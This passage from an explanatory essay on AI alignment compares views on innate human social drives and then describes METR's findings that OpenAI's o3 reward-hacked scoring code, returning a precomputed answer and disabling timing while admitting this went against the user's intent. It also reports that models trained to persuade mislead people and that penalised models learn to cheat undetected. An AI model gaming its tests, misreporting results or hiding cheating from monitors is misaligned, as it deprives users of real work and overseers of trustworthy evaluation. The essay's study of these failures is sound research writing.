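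In the 2024 version of the theory, Byrnes said he was very sure of the innate detectors and the learning circuit, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less sure of the particular social drives. Rodent studies show that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can control innate social behaviour, but the human hypothalamus is too small and deep for ordinary brain scans to show much, so Byrnes can only guess where the signal for another person arises.

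### Few drives or many

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, thinks evolution supplied much less. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he proposes that the brain starts with a general way of learning, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns the rest. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That tissue developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as normal. This is good evidence that experience shapes the cortex, which Byrnes accepts, but it has little bearing on drives, since rewiring a ferret's vision doesn't remove its hunger.

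In an online discussion with Byrnes, Cannell said he thinks the main human drives are curiosity and empowerment, a drive to gain influence over what happens. Status brings influence, so people would learn to seek it without an innate drive for it. He thinks anger is innate but revenge is just what people plan when they are angry. Byrnes objected that people seek revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, so it can't be a means to other ends. But anger could explain that without a separate drive for revenge.

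Despite their disagreement, both men's views imply that an AI that learned to model people would not automatically care about them. Cannell accepts that empathy depends partly on an innate circuit, and both think a machine could be very capable without such a circuit.

They differ more over what developers should do. Byrnes wants researchers to understand human social drives well enough to build suitable versions into an AI's reward function before anyone reproduces the brain's ability to learn. Developers could leave out spite and status-seeking, but they would have to solve the symbol grounding problem themselves, so that the AI cared about real people and not, say, pictures of smiling faces.

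Cannell would also include something like empathy, but he thinks people learn most of their long-term values from their culture. That makes the training environment more important, and he expects developers to train and test AIs in simulated worlds with realistic people. Byrnes doubts that anyone could know in advance whether an AI's concern for others in a simulation would extend to humans outside it. Cannell thinks it would be strange if such an AI failed to recognise real humans as thinking beings. But Byrnes's example of factory farming suggests that recognition is not enough to ensure concern, since people can respond to an animal as a companion or treat it as a product.

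The result of training in the right environment also depends on what the learner concludes from it. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a child whose parents punish her for stealing a cookie. She could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". A five-year-old is bad at judging when she will get caught, so "never steal" might work better for her and become a lasting habit. Yudkowsky replies that the Soviet Union tried to remake people by conditioning and failed because people have innate instincts. The Soviet failure is weak evidence about AI, since no government has controlled a person's experience as closely as developers control a model's training. Alexander's example is more worrying, because a learner that was good at judging when it would get caught would do better with the second rule.

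### A model that admitted cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests in which models seemed to know the user's goal but didn't act on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tasks in programming and AI research. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a scoring program checked the result and timed it. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

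METR then asked o3 whether this behavior fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. Unlike the boat-racing system, which had no concept of a race, o3 could say what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on another task. METR ran the model 20 times with each of four added instructions, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the instruction presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. By contrast, METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although people earned more money for higher scores.

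The behaviour depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 percent of runs on a broad set of tasks but in about 30 percent on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked. Other researchers tested five models in similar scenarios and found that o3 exploited flaws the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 did so less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models are not always worse.

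### What training can change

Training can turn a model's information about what people want into better behavior. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on sample answers written by people and on people's rankings of the model's answers. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to have contained more information about people, so the training probably changed how it used the information it had.

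Written principles can work too. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its answers according to a short list of principles, and trained it on the revisions. They then rewarded it for answers that a model judged to fit the principles better. People rated the final model as less harmful than one trained on human judgements about harm.

Training on human feedback rewards a model for answers that a judge approves, which may not be the answers people need. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training could make models better at convincing people without making the models better at the task, so people accepted more wrong answers.

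METR suspects that o3 cheated partly because the tests resemble the training that rewards models for high scores more than the training that teaches them to follow people's wishes. More training in following people's wishes, in more varied settings, might solve the problem. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and OpenAI has found that models sometimes respond by cheating undetected. METR suggests that developers instead use the monitor to find and fix flaws in the scoring.

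### Misunderstanding or indifference?

If a model cheats because it has misunderstood the user, developers can explain the goal more clearly or improve the model's ability to infer goals. Neither fix will help much if the model understands the goal but is indifferent to it. The two explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Test | If it misunderstands the goal | If it is indifferent to the goal |
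|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user wants before it acts | It answers wrongly or is unsure | It answers correctly |
| State the goal plainly | Its conduct improves | Its conduct changes little |
| Stop the shortcut from raising its score | It may go on making the same mistake | It stops taking the shortcut |
| Compare its errors across many tasks | Some raise its score and others lower it | They mostly raise its score |

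The results for o3 on the graphics-chip task look more like indifference. But METR questioned o3 only after it had produced the plan, and a model may recognise a problem only when someone asks about it, as Claude did with Jake's shoe box. METR and OpenAI also read some of o3's private reasoning and found it reasoning about the exploits. So o3 exploited the scoring deliberately, though it may not have been thinking about what the user wanted.

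On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits did fit the user's intentions. It may have misunderstood those users, or treated the tests as a game in which any trick was fair. A model could also care about the user's goal but care more about its score. Researchers could test for this by making cheating more harmful and checking whether the model cheats less. METR's version about helping scientists partly tested this, but o3 may have realised that the scenario was artificial.

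Good behavior is harder to interpret than cheating, because a model whose goal is approval and one whose goal is to help will act alike as long as people approve only of real help. Researchers can tell them apart only where a bad answer would win approval, and only if the model doesn't identify the situation as a possible test. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that researchers need some assumption about how the model turns its goals into actions.

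Researchers could get some of the missing evidence by altering a model's internal activity, as they did to study how a model tracks characters' beliefs. This time they would change its representation of what its user wants. If that changed the model's answers about the user but not its plans, the model would represent the user's goal without acting on it.
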